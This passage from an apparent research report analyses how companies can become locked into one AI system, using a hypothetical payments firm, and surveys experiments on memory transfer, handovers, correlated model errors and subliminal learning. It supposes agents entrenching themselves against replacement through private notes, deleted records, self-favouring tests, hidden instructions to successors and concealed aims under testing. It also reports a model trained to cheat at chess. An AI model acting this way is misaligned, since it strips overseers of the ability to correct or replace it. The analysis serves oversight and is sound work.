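| Earnings from upgrade | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Extra pay for manager | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Result for owners | 0 | −3 | −5 |

The board may later discover that the upgrade was a mistake, but dismissing the manager would raise the loss from 3 million to 5 million. If he owns 5% of the shares, he gains 2 million in pay and loses 0.15 million as a shareholder. The upgrade would leave him worse off only if he owned more than two-thirds of the company.

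The owners can also lose from a profitable investment. If the upgrade earned 11 million under the manager and 5 million under a successor, its profit under the manager would be 1 million. But his advantage over the successor would grow by 6 million and his pay by 3 million, leaving the owners 2 million worse off. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that a board may sometimes be right to block a profitable project because of the bargaining power it would give the manager.

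Managers can also tie other people to themselves. Shleifer and Vishny argue that a manager has reason to prefer unwritten promises, which rest on his own reputation, to written contracts, which would stay with the company after he left. They mention Steven Spielberg's threat to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. Similarly, a Marram agent might work out with a partner bank's agent how to resend failed files. If the arrangement exists only in their messages, a replacement will not have that information.

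### Which assumptions hold for an AI agent

An AI agent that chooses a company's software architecture, documentation and tools resembles this manager in some ways. It spends Marram's money, and the supervisors approve most of its designs without being able to judge them properly, because eight people cannot read everything that forty instances write in a week. Shleifer and Vishny assume that the manager's board is in much the same position.

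The assumption that the investment is specific to the manager is plausible for only some of an agent's choices. Any capable model can read ordinary code in a common programming language, but private abbreviations or tools fitted to one model's habits could be much more useful to that model than to a rival. They would presumably be just as useful to a fresh instance of the same model, so they protect the model but don't help an agent that cares only about the survival of its own running copy.

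Some kinds of dependence are also harder to reverse than others. Shleifer and Vishny point out that hiring workers is a poor way for a manager to entrench himself, because a successor can dismiss them. Likewise, an agent does little to entrench itself by writing a small tool that another model can rewrite in an afternoon. But if an agent converts a year of transfer records to a private format and deletes the originals, Marram may be unable to undo the damage.

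The assumption about motive is the hardest to apply to AI agents. The manager is paid more if he is hard to replace, but an AI agent draws no salary. Shleifer and Vishny ask only how managers would put themselves in a position to get what they want, whatever that is, so the argument could apply to any aim that an agent can pursue better by staying. An agent that was secretly diverting money over several years would have such an aim. An agent that only wanted tonight's report to look free of problems might not, because it would have little reason to care who did the work next year.

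In the model, only the manager's shareholding holds him back. A manager who owned the whole railway would refuse the upgrade, because he would bear the full loss of 3 million to gain 2 million. An agent has no shares, but its aims may match Marram's to some degree, which would restrain it in the same way. A perfectly aligned agent would behave like the manager who owned the whole railway. A misaligned agent that wanted to stay and gave no weight to Marram's losses would keep entrenching itself until the supervisors stopped it or it had nothing more to gain.

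Shleifer and Vishny suggest several countermeasures for companies. One is to limit what a division may invest, so that headquarters can see results before the division's manager spends more. Marram could similarly limit how many custom tools its agents build before another model has used the existing ones. Another is generous severance pay, which gives a manager less reason to entrench himself, but nobody could design the equivalent for an agent without knowing what the agent wanted.

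Evidence of entrenchment is hard to interpret even when it concerns human managers. Shleifer and Vishny cite studies in which managers who owned few shares made acquisitions that lowered their companies' value. They admit that it would be extremely difficult to rule out the simpler explanation that managers undertake the projects they enjoy. Marram's supervisors would have the same trouble with an agent's private abbreviations, since its training may have rewarded short notes.

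### Four ways to lose every substitute

A company that depends on AI agents in general comes to depend on one particular system when it has no acceptable substitute for the one it uses. This can happen in any of four ways.

Only one system may be good enough, or only one may have permission to do the work. To check the first possibility, the supervisors can give each rival a sample of last month's failed transfers and compare its repairs with the ones that worked. To check the second, they need only look at the lists of systems that the partner banks and Marram's security staff have approved. If only one system is on every list, Marram has no substitute, however well the rivals did on the sample. Either situation can arise without anyone planning it, because one maker may be ahead of the others, and few companies seek approval for a second system while the first is working well. A system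 acting to keep its place could also contribute by writing acceptance tests that favor its way of doing the job.

The switch may also take longer than the company can last without its agents. Marram can measure how long a switch takes by moving part of the live work to another model. It can estimate how long it would last by running without its agents for a day or two and seeing how fast unexplained failures accumulate. Suppose the switch takes ten weeks. When Marram had sixty engineers who could run payments by hand, it could have waited that long. With eight supervisors, it starts turning customers away within days. Its AI system and the rivals on sale may be the same in both cases, so staff cuts alone can turn general dependence into dependence on one system, even if no agent deliberately prolongs the switch.

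Another obstacle is accumulated state that cannot be moved in usable form. Copying the files does little to show that another model can use them. A better test is to give both the present model and another model problems that depend on the notes, first with the notes and then without them. If the notes help the present model a great deal and the other model hardly at all, Marram has moved the files but not the knowledge. Later experiments measure such losses. Some of the state may not be in any lasting file. Schieferdecker observes that agents' plans and memory objects are machine-generated, often overwritten and partly short-lived, unlike the versioned documents that human engineers approve. This is drift, as is most untidy note-taking. To look for intent, the supervisors could compare notes from before and after the agent had a chance to learn of its replacement. If the notes became harder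 for other models to use only afterwards, and nothing else about the work had changed, untidiness would be a weak explanation.

Finally, every substitute may have the fault that prompted the removal. The supervisors can recreate the situation in which they first noticed the fault and test each candidate in it. If all of them fail, Marram has no suitable replacement. If one passes, that is encouraging but not conclusive, since a system that conceals its aims may behave well when it suspects a test. Similar training can give rival systems the same fault by accident, and later measurements show how often their errors coincide. A system could also spread its fault deliberately by leaving instructions in the notes for its successor. Testing the candidate with and without the notes would help reveal this.

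Ordinary decisions, each sensible at the time, can produce all four without any system intending it. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to describe a similar process among large numbers of AI users. People who each delegate in a way that suits them can together end up in a "sociotechnical lock-in" that lowers everyone's standards of knowledge. The model is about reliance on AI in general, but small decisions can also accumulate inside a single company. The difficulty of removing a system is therefore poor evidence that it is misaligned.

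### Whether capable AI makes migration cheap

The progress that makes companies dependent on AI may also help them change systems. If agents can write Marram's payments software, they should be able to adapt it to another model, rewrite the notes in plain language and run last year's transfers through the new system to check that the results match. On this view, companies should become less dependent on any one system as AI improves, even as they rely more on AI in general.

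Early in 2026, an index of software shares fell by about a quarter in three months as investors worried that companies would use coding agents to build programs they had previously rented. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) agrees that small teams with AI agents can now produce in days or weeks what once took large teams months, but considers the fear exaggerated for most kinds of business software. Common estimates put operation, maintenance and eventual retirement at 60–80% of a program's lifetime cost. Vendors can also use the same AI tools as their customers to raise switching costs, by fitting their products more closely to each customer's work. A company that leaves a vendor and builds its own software comes to rely on outside AI to maintain it, so it may replace one dependence with another.

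For Marram, the argument that AI makes migration cheap is strongest where the work is well documented and the results are easy to check. Payments code meets both conditions if the company has kept its transfer records, because a new system should produce the same balances from the same transfers. The argument is weaker where the delay does not come from engineering. A better model would not make a bank approve it faster or recover records that the company never kept. In the earlier worked example, a switch without a fallback would cost 21.2 million dollars, of which engineering was only 1 million, so free engineering would save less than 5%. Cutting the switch from ten weeks to two would reduce the total to 9.2 million.

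Marram would also need a second AI that it could trust with the migration, because it no longer has enough engineers to do it by hand. If only the present system can work with the payments code well enough to plan the migration, the supervisors would have to rely on the system they suspect to arrange its own removal. If an unrelated model can plan and carry out the migration, Marram can use that model instead. The supervisors can check this before they suspect anything, by having the second model take over the transfers for a single bank and timing how long it takes.

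## Experiments on moving work and memory between models

Researchers have run small trials in which one model takes over work or memory left by another. The files are easy to copy. Zhao and Zhao moved an installed agent from Codex, OpenAI's harness, to Anthropic's Claude Code, which changed both the model and the harness. The agent's identity record, its memory and the numbers of 22 past tasks arrived intact. Zhao and Zhao claim only that these records carried over, not that the agent behaved the same way afterwards.

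It is harder to tell whether a new model can use what it receives. The most direct evidence comes from *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026), in which two models answered questions from each other's memories.

### Four memory formats

Goyal and Ray scripted 48 artificial histories and wrote 160 questions about each, covering plain facts, changes over time, contradictions and things with more than one name. The answers were random codes, so a model could not have learned them in training or guessed them. Both models, Llama 3.1 8B (about 8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 7B (about 7 billion), were small and open-weight.

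They stored each history in four formats. With a full transcript, the model rereads the whole history for every question. With a searchable transcript, a program splits the text into chunks and gives the model the eight that best match the question. Notes are a summary that a model writes in its own words, within a size limit. Fixed records are facts that a model enters into a form designed in advance. At Marram, the form might have one slot for a bank's name and another for the characters that bank rejects.

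The quality of the notes and the fixed records could depend on which model wrote them, so each model wrote both kinds and then answered questions from every store.

| Memory format | Writer | Llama's correct answers (%) | Qwen's correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | – | 71.2 | 91.1 |
| Searchable transcript | – | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| Notes | Llama | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.5 | 47.2 |
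| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6 | 98.8 |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 84.5 | 98.8 |

The fixed records moved with almost no loss, and changing the writer changed accuracy by an average of 0.04 percentage points. But Goyal and Ray had designed the form around the events in their own histories, so it had a field for every fact. Marram could design a form for banks' file formats and deadlines, but it would struggle to foresee that it also needed a field for a repair that looked right and then failed.

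The results for notes varied far more. Qwen scored 13.28 points lower with Llama's notes than with notes it had written itself from the same history, while Llama scored 9.91 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own. Both models did badly with Llama's notes and better with Qwen's, which gives no support to the idea that each model writes notes only it can use well. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 64.5%. When Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own style, accuracy fell slightly.

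The 13-point gap also overstates what a company would lose by switching. If a company replaced Llama with Qwen and handed over the notes, accuracy would fall 3.7 points, from 37.6% to 33.9%. The 13-point gap compares Qwen using Llama's notes with Qwen using notes it had taken itself from the start. That is a fair measure of how much better the memory could have been, but the company never had that better memory.

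Before collecting their main results, Goyal and Ray recorded four predictions and decided to count each as confirmed only if the effect was reliably larger than five points. Two failed. They had expected a model to do worse with inherited notes than with its own, averaged over both directions, and a change of writer to harm notes more than fixed records. The estimates were −1.47 and −1.51 points, slightly the opposite of what they had predicted, because Llama's gain cancelled out Qwen's loss. But a company moves in only one direction, so it can still be harmed by inheriting poor notes even when the average effect is harmless.

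The other two predictions held. One concerned the search program, which turns each chunk into a list of numbers to compare it with a question. A newer version produces numbers that don't match the old ones. Converting every chunk again raised accuracy by 11.90 points, but converting only half raised it by 4.96. The old and new lists had the same length, so no error message appeared, and a half-finished migration could easily be mistaken for a finished one.

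### Repair and the raw history

Goyal and Ray tested the remaining prediction, about repair, by having the new model try to improve the notes it had inherited, using either the notes alone or the full original history. The target was 90% of the accuracy that the new model reached with its own notes. With the inherited notes alone, neither model reached the target in any of the 48 histories. With the full history, Qwen reached it in 34 of the 48, at a median cost of about 76 cents. Llama reached it in none, because every attempt hit its output limit before finishing. Averaged over both directions, having the full history added 8.90 points.

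Llama apparently failed because its rewriting damaged Qwen's notes. Unedited, those notes had given it better scores than its own. In a separate test, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites. So a company can make an inherited memory worse by asking the new model to tidy it.

*MIGRO* (2026), which describes a memory system designed to outlast any one model, includes a short proof of why notes alone may be impossible to repair. If two different histories lead to the same notes, no model, however capable, can be sure of using them to correctly answer a question whose answer differs between the histories. For example, if a project's budget rises from 17 to 19 and the notes keep only the latest figure, a better model cannot work out the first one. The system therefore keeps the exact text and allows approximation only in the index used to find it. After a change of model, it kept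 99.9% of the quality of a complete rebuild by the new model.

Marram's harness could save every file a bank sends and every reply to a transfer. But such records contain personal data, and Goyal and Ray advise companies to encrypt them, limit access and set a date for deleting them. Marram's fourteen months of records would also be far too long for a model to read at once, whereas every history in the experiment fitted easily into both models' input.

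General lessons may transfer between models better than particular facts. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, whether that model was stronger or weaker, though their own memories helped most. But few companies have anything like the fixed records used in experiments. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026), Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues point out that developers usually tie an agent's memory to its own code and to one storage system. They add that agent memory has no common language like SQL, which lets programs work with many different databases.

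### Taking over unfinished work

A replacement may also have to continue a conversation or task that the old model began. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested every ordered pair of nine models in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. One model handled a conversation up to the last turn, and another wrote the final reply. They compared the second model's performance with its performance when it had handled the whole conversation itself.

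In a test where models had to follow instructions that accumulated over three turns, the handover changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points. In a test of answering questions about a passage, the change was at most about 4 points either way. The effect was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 pairs in the first test and 16 in the second, compared with about four expected by chance. The largest gain came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 began and the much weaker GPT-5 nano finished. This gain is probably weak evidence about switching itself, because the strong model's earlier replies gave the weak one a good example to follow.

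The passage test is more worrying for a company that has removed a faulty system. The second model sometimes kept the first model's answers instead of checking the passage again, even though the passage was in view throughout. Similarly, a replacement at Marram might accept an account marked as balanced without checking the bank's files, even if they were available.

Khraishi and colleagues also found that a simple sum predicts much of the change when model B takes over from model A:

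Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B)

Here μ is the average change over all pairs, α(A) is how much A's conversations tend to help or harm whichever model follows, and β(B) is how well B tends to cope with other models' conversations. The sum accounts for about 70% of the variation in each test, so a company could estimate the risk of a handover without trying every pair. But a model's β in one test correlated only weakly with its β in the other (about 0.2), so the company would have to measure β on the kind of work it does.

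*The Handoff Tax* (2026), by Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, gives a clearer picture of how much the old record helps, because it used longer tasks and stronger models. The team ran coding agents 58,000 times on 500 real software problems, switching partway through between a cheap and an expensive model, with one pair of Claude models and one pair of GPT-5.6 models. The table shows how much of the quality gap between the two models each handover closed, where 0% means no better than the cheap model alone and 100% means as good as the expensive one.

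| Handover | Claude, full record | Claude, edited files only | GPT, full record | GPT, edited files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model to expensive | 47% | 64% | 36% | 84% |
| Expensive model to cheap | 50% | 28% | 79% | 53% |

Having the other model's record helped the weak model but hurt the strong one. With the Claude pair, discarding the cheap model's work and starting again solved more problems than continuing from the full record. It also cost less, at 90 cents a task, including the discarded work, compared with $1.61.

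*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a weaker model can often finish what a stronger one has begun. Kimi K3 alone solved 73.5% of a set of hard coding tasks. When it handed over to a much smaller Qwen model after 45% of its usual number of steps, the pair solved 72.6% and the cost fell by 61.5%, though this saving counts the small model's running costs as zero. For Marram, this suggests that a fallback need not match the present system on everything if the hardest work is already done.

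When an agent takes over work without a record of what was done, its effort often rises more than its success rate falls. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents at 181 points and had other agents take over. Successors that received the earlier agent's log or notes needed 20–59% fewer steps than those that received only the files, and the share of tasks they solved was 1 to 15 percentage points higher. Without a record, successors spent much of their time working out what the first agent had changed and tested.

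An agent that takes over coding work can rerun a test at any time, but one that takes over from Marram's agents would have to wait for the next quarter-end.

### The same files on a different model

A new model that can read the old files may still act on them differently than the old model did. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure. They then put each model in workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields, where someone urged it to break a rule.

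Across 5,760 runs, some without these files, every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules before the scenario began. When pressed, Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of cases, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Replacing Gemma with GLM lowered compliance by 3.3 points, and replacing it with DeepSeek lowered it by 2.5, though the second difference was barely statistically significant. The 0.7-point difference between DeepSeek and GLM could be due to chance. The files raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and made no clear difference to the other two.

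These differences are small, and the researchers wrote the files themselves, so the results may not hold for a memory that one model has built up over months. They still show that asking a new model about its intentions is a poor check. Even if a replacement at Marram readily agreed never to mark an unbalanced account as balanced, the supervisors would have to test it with some unbalanced accounts.

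### Prompts that only one model can read

Some accumulated state is stored as numbers rather than text. A soft prompt is a list of numbers that developers train to steer one particular model, for example towards one user's taste in films. The numbers don't work with another model. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Start Over*, trained a converter that translates many users' soft prompts at once for another model.

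Researchers tested a converter that adapts trained prompts to a new model by predicting the star ratings that about 30,000 Amazon customers gave to films and television programmes. Retraining every prompt for the new model took 24 hours. Training the converter on 2,000 of the users took about half an hour, which is 98% less time, and the converted prompts gave slightly more accurate predictions. Accuracy also held up when the researchers passed the prompts through a chain of five models.

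This is good evidence that a company can sometimes recover state that looks tied to one model. But the converter learned from the customers' original ratings, so a company that had kept the prompts and deleted the ratings could not have trained it this way. The tests also covered only small models and recommendation data, which is much simpler than the knowledge needed to run a payments company.

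### The price of an empty cache

Part of the apparent cost of switching comes from the way AI services charge. An agent's harness usually resends the earlier conversation with every request, and services charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. They also store the results of processing recent text in a cache and charge much less for text that is still there. Engineers call the cache warm if it holds the customer's text and cold if it does not.

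Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, sent the same history to an incumbent service with a warm cache and to a destination service with a cold one. The destination charged 1,225% more for a history of 10,000 tokens, 2,412% more for 100,000 and 2,529% more for 200,000. These increases are not purely a penalty for leaving, because they compare a discounted price with a full one, and the incumbent also charges far more when its own cache is cold. The paper's figures for 100,000 tokens imply the following relative prices.

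| Service and state of its cache | Price of the same request |
|---|---|
| Incumbent, warm cache | 1 |
| Destination, cold cache | 25 |
| Incumbent, cold cache | 45 |

The destination was therefore 44% cheaper than the incumbent when neither had the history cached. Lu and colleagues conclude that the large premium is the value of the incumbent's cache, not a penalty on the destination. Customers lose the cache discount when they leave, but also whenever the incumbent clears the cache.

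The ratio of 25 arises mostly because the destination model's full price per token was about 20 times the incumbent's discounted price, and the destination model split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens. Together these differences would make the request about 28 times as expensive, but the incumbent's discount did not apply to the new question or the answer, which lowered the ratio slightly.

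The price difference is tiny. Loading 100,000 tokens costs one or two US cents at the destination's list price, and later requests can use the destination's own cache. Marram could move the histories of all forty instances for less than a dollar. Even at a hundred times that price, the bill would be under a hundred dollars, compared with 21.2 million for a switch without a fallback. Cache pricing is therefore a real switching cost but a very weak source of particular dependence. Firms' reports of migration time are a better guide to the costs that matter, and portability rules would do more good if they covered records rather than cache discounts.

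### Records left by a system under suspicion

No model in these experiments deliberately made its records unreadable. Llama's notes were poor because they left out facts, not because of an attempt to avoid replacement. Some of the results should still apply to a system that did this deliberately. The proof in *MIGRO* doesn't depend on why a fact is missing, so deliberate omissions would be just as impossible to repair from the notes alone. A stronger replacement might interpret the surviving notes better than these small models could, but it couldn't recover the missing facts from them either.

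A raw history that the agent cannot edit offers some protection against both carelessness and sabotage. If the harness saves what each bank sends, an agent cannot hide a bank's habits by leaving them out of its notes. It could still withhold its reasons, or avoid transfers that would reveal something useful to a successor. Fixed records would make private abbreviations harder to use but would not stop an agent from entering a false deadline.

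Marram would also have to decide whether to give the replacement the old notes, which might contain months of useful knowledge but might also carry the fault across. The coding experiments suggest that a capable successor can often manage without the notes but has to do more work. Nobody has measured how much more work this would take at a company whose knowledge takes a year to collect.

The supervisors could find out while they still trust the system. They could give a second model the raw records for one bank, have it write its own notes, and compare them with the agents' notes. If the second set worked nearly as well, Marram could safely throw the first away. If the agents' notes left out an important fact from the records, the supervisors should ask why.

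## Measurements of whether rival models share the same faults

A new model would not help Marram if it also marked unbalanced accounts as balanced, even if Marram moved every record intact. Having several rivals to choose from protects Marram much less if they tend to have the same faults.

### The odds of finding an acceptable substitute

Suppose Marram has n possible substitutes. With probability c, all of them have the fault that prompted the removal, so none is acceptable. Otherwise each one is acceptable with probability q, regardless of the others. The chance that at least one is acceptable is then

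(1 − c)(1 − (1 − q)^n)

The table uses illustrative values, with q set at 0.7.

| Number of substitutes | Chance if c = 0 | Chance if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.80 |

If c is 0.2, the chance of finding an acceptable substitute cannot exceed 0.8, however many vendors there are. A company that assumed rivals fail independently would overestimate this chance. If each of three rivals had a 56% chance of being acceptable, the company would expect to find a substitute 91% of the time, but the true figure would be 78%.

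In the earlier example, removing the present system cost $7.2 million with a good fallback, and a year without any AI cost $83.2 million. If Marram kept three rivals ready and had to do without AI when none was acceptable, removal would cost $24.0 million on average. An unlimited number of vendors would lower that only to $22.4 million, but halving c would lower it to $16.6 million. Once a company has a few fallbacks, it gains more by making them less alike than by adding another.

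Learning theory gives a reason to expect both kinds of failure. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors caused by random choices during training from errors caused by the training data. If k models learn from separate data and each gets a case wrong with probability e, they all get it wrong with probability e^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. If they all learn from the same data and those data lack some rare kind of case, every model may fail on it, however accurate the models are overall. At Marram, the rare case might be a small bank whose unusual file format appears nowhere in the text AI developers collect.

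### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes that language models made on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This measure excludes correct answers because two good models often agree simply by both being right.

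On Helm, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both missed, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

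Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture added 7.6 points, and models of similar size also agreed more. Larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they had different developers and architectures. The rivals most able to take over Marram's payments may therefore also be the ones most likely to repeat the mistakes of its present system.

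Shared mistakes also make it harder to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the same developer. If Marram asked a second model to audit the accounts, the audit would probably miss some of the errors for the same reason.

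### What counts as independent

Random guessing may be the wrong comparison. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and models that get it wrong choose the most tempting one three-quarters of the time and each of the others one-eighth of the time. Two unrelated models would then give the same answer to 59% of such questions that they both got wrong, almost exactly the figure from Helm.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this objection on the same two leaderboards. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so this is partly a researcher's challenge to his own earlier result. The team used a standard method from educational testing, in which the chance that model j is right about item i is

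σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the total into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item so that the method could account for tempting wrong answers. They then tested whether models still agreed more than ability and difficulty would predict. On HELM, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

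However, the method estimates which questions are difficult from the models' own answers. If every model has the same fault, the method classifies the questions they all get wrong as hard, and the results don't show the fault. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked unrelated, but the correlation returned as the researchers added models from other developers. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without any link between the models, so deciding whether models are linked requires a judgment about what independence should look like, as well as data.

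The question remains open for Helm. The evidence from the Hugging Face models is clearer: they fell into two groups, which matched the models' developers more closely than their accuracy or subject. This is good evidence that common origins produce some shared faults, although the comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how many.

If two models both misread a bank's file, the second is a poor substitute for the first, but what Marram should do about it depends on the cause. If the models share the fault because they have similar origins, a model with different origins may avoid it. If the file is hard to read, changing vendors won't help, and Marram needs a person or an ordinary program to check it.

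### Newer measurements

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured errors in forecasts instead of exam answers. Three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82 for every pair, whereas Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

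These correlations are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. A high correlation may therefore show only that the models lacked the same information, rather than that they share a flaw in their reasoning. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

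Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether a buyer could identify in advance which models would fail differently. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined, the distance between them is

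(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If each answer compresses to 100 bytes and the two together compress to 130, the distance is 0.3. If together they compress to 190, they share little structure and the distance is 0.9. The researchers then removed the part of the distance that came only from the answers' length and choice of characters.

On all ten families of benchmarks, pairs of models with a larger adjusted distance gave the same wrong answers less often, after allowing for accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.216. The baseline used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, which addresses part of the objection to Kim and colleagues. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes after allowing for the compression measure.

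Tieman and Markou also formed teams of five models that answered by majority vote. Teams chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for teams whose individual models were equally accurate. The researchers suggest the gain was small partly because current models differ so little. A buyer can therefore do somewhat better by choosing models for diversity than by brand, but probably cannot find a set of models on sale that err independently.

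None of these percentages estimates c. The 60% agreement on Helm concerns single questions that two models both missed, whereas c is the chance that every rival has one particular fault. To learn about c, Marram would have to test the rivals for that fault. Even the early results would be quite informative, because each failure makes a common fault more likely. With the illustrative values, the first rival has a 56% chance of passing. If it fails, the second rival's chance falls to 38%, and if that fails too, the third's falls to 19%.

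### Distillation

Rival models may also share a fault because one was distilled from another. In distillation, developers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, usually to get much of the teacher's ability at lower cost.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a physics study, gives unusually direct evidence that distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, passes on mistakes along with ability. It tested programs that classify sprays of particles from collisions. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than an identical model trained without a teacher did. Distillation still removed many more mistakes than it added. If language models behave similarly, developers have a good reason to distil, and a buyer who compares only overall accuracy will see the improvement but not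 the inherited faults.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, looked for signs that language-model agents had inherited behaviour from other models. They gave 18 models from eight providers customer-service tasks and compared their behaviour with that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They focused on optional steps, such as looking up a reservation again before cancelling it, because steps that every agent must take give no evidence of an agent's origins. Kimi-K2, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6% of these choices, slightly more than the 81.0% for Claude Opus 4.1, which comes from the same developer as Sonnet.

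To check that distillation could produce such a resemblance, Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude's work. The model's similarity to Claude in tool use rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. This shows that a small amount of distillation can pass on working habits. The result doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled Claude, since similar training data or methods might lead to similar habits. A habit of checking reservations twice is harmless, and the researchers did not test whether Kimi-K2 had inherited any dangerous behaviour.

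### Traits hidden in training data

A developer who trains a student model on a faulty teacher's outputs may pass on the fault even after trying to remove every trace of it from those outputs. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it also began to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the training data contained no words about animals.

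The original experiments found this effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model, meaning the same trained weights before further training. In theory, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation. An instruction such as "love owls" shifts a model's internal activity in a direction that is partly specific to that model, so another model picks up the trait less reliably.

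Later work has extended the effect to more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a Qwen model so that it cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. A copy of the original model trained only on the cheating model's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. The copy learned from the probabilities the cheating model gave to each possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text.

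The same team tested transfer between different base models. A Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters passed some of the skill to a Qwen student through unrelated text. After the same kind of training, a Nemotron student showed no detectable gain, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for a comparison student.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a common base is not strictly necessary. They repeated the experiment thousands of times with small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and counted a run as a clear transfer if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

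| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in preference in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer also occurred between different models, but it was usually much weaker. The advantage of a common base disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. In that setting, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this transfer was hardly hidden, because the teacher gave higher probabilities to animal names even where the text contained none. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing transferred once the researchers excluded those names.

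Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a training method that restricts how the weights can change, and found that it disappeared when training could change all the weights freely. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found it much stronger under tight restrictions. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, the most restricted student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for an unrestricted student. But unrestricted students also acquired the preference when they had far more data, and other kinds of restriction had the same effect as LoRA. LoRA alone therefore doesn't seem to be responsible, though the strength of transfer depends on how the developer trains the student.

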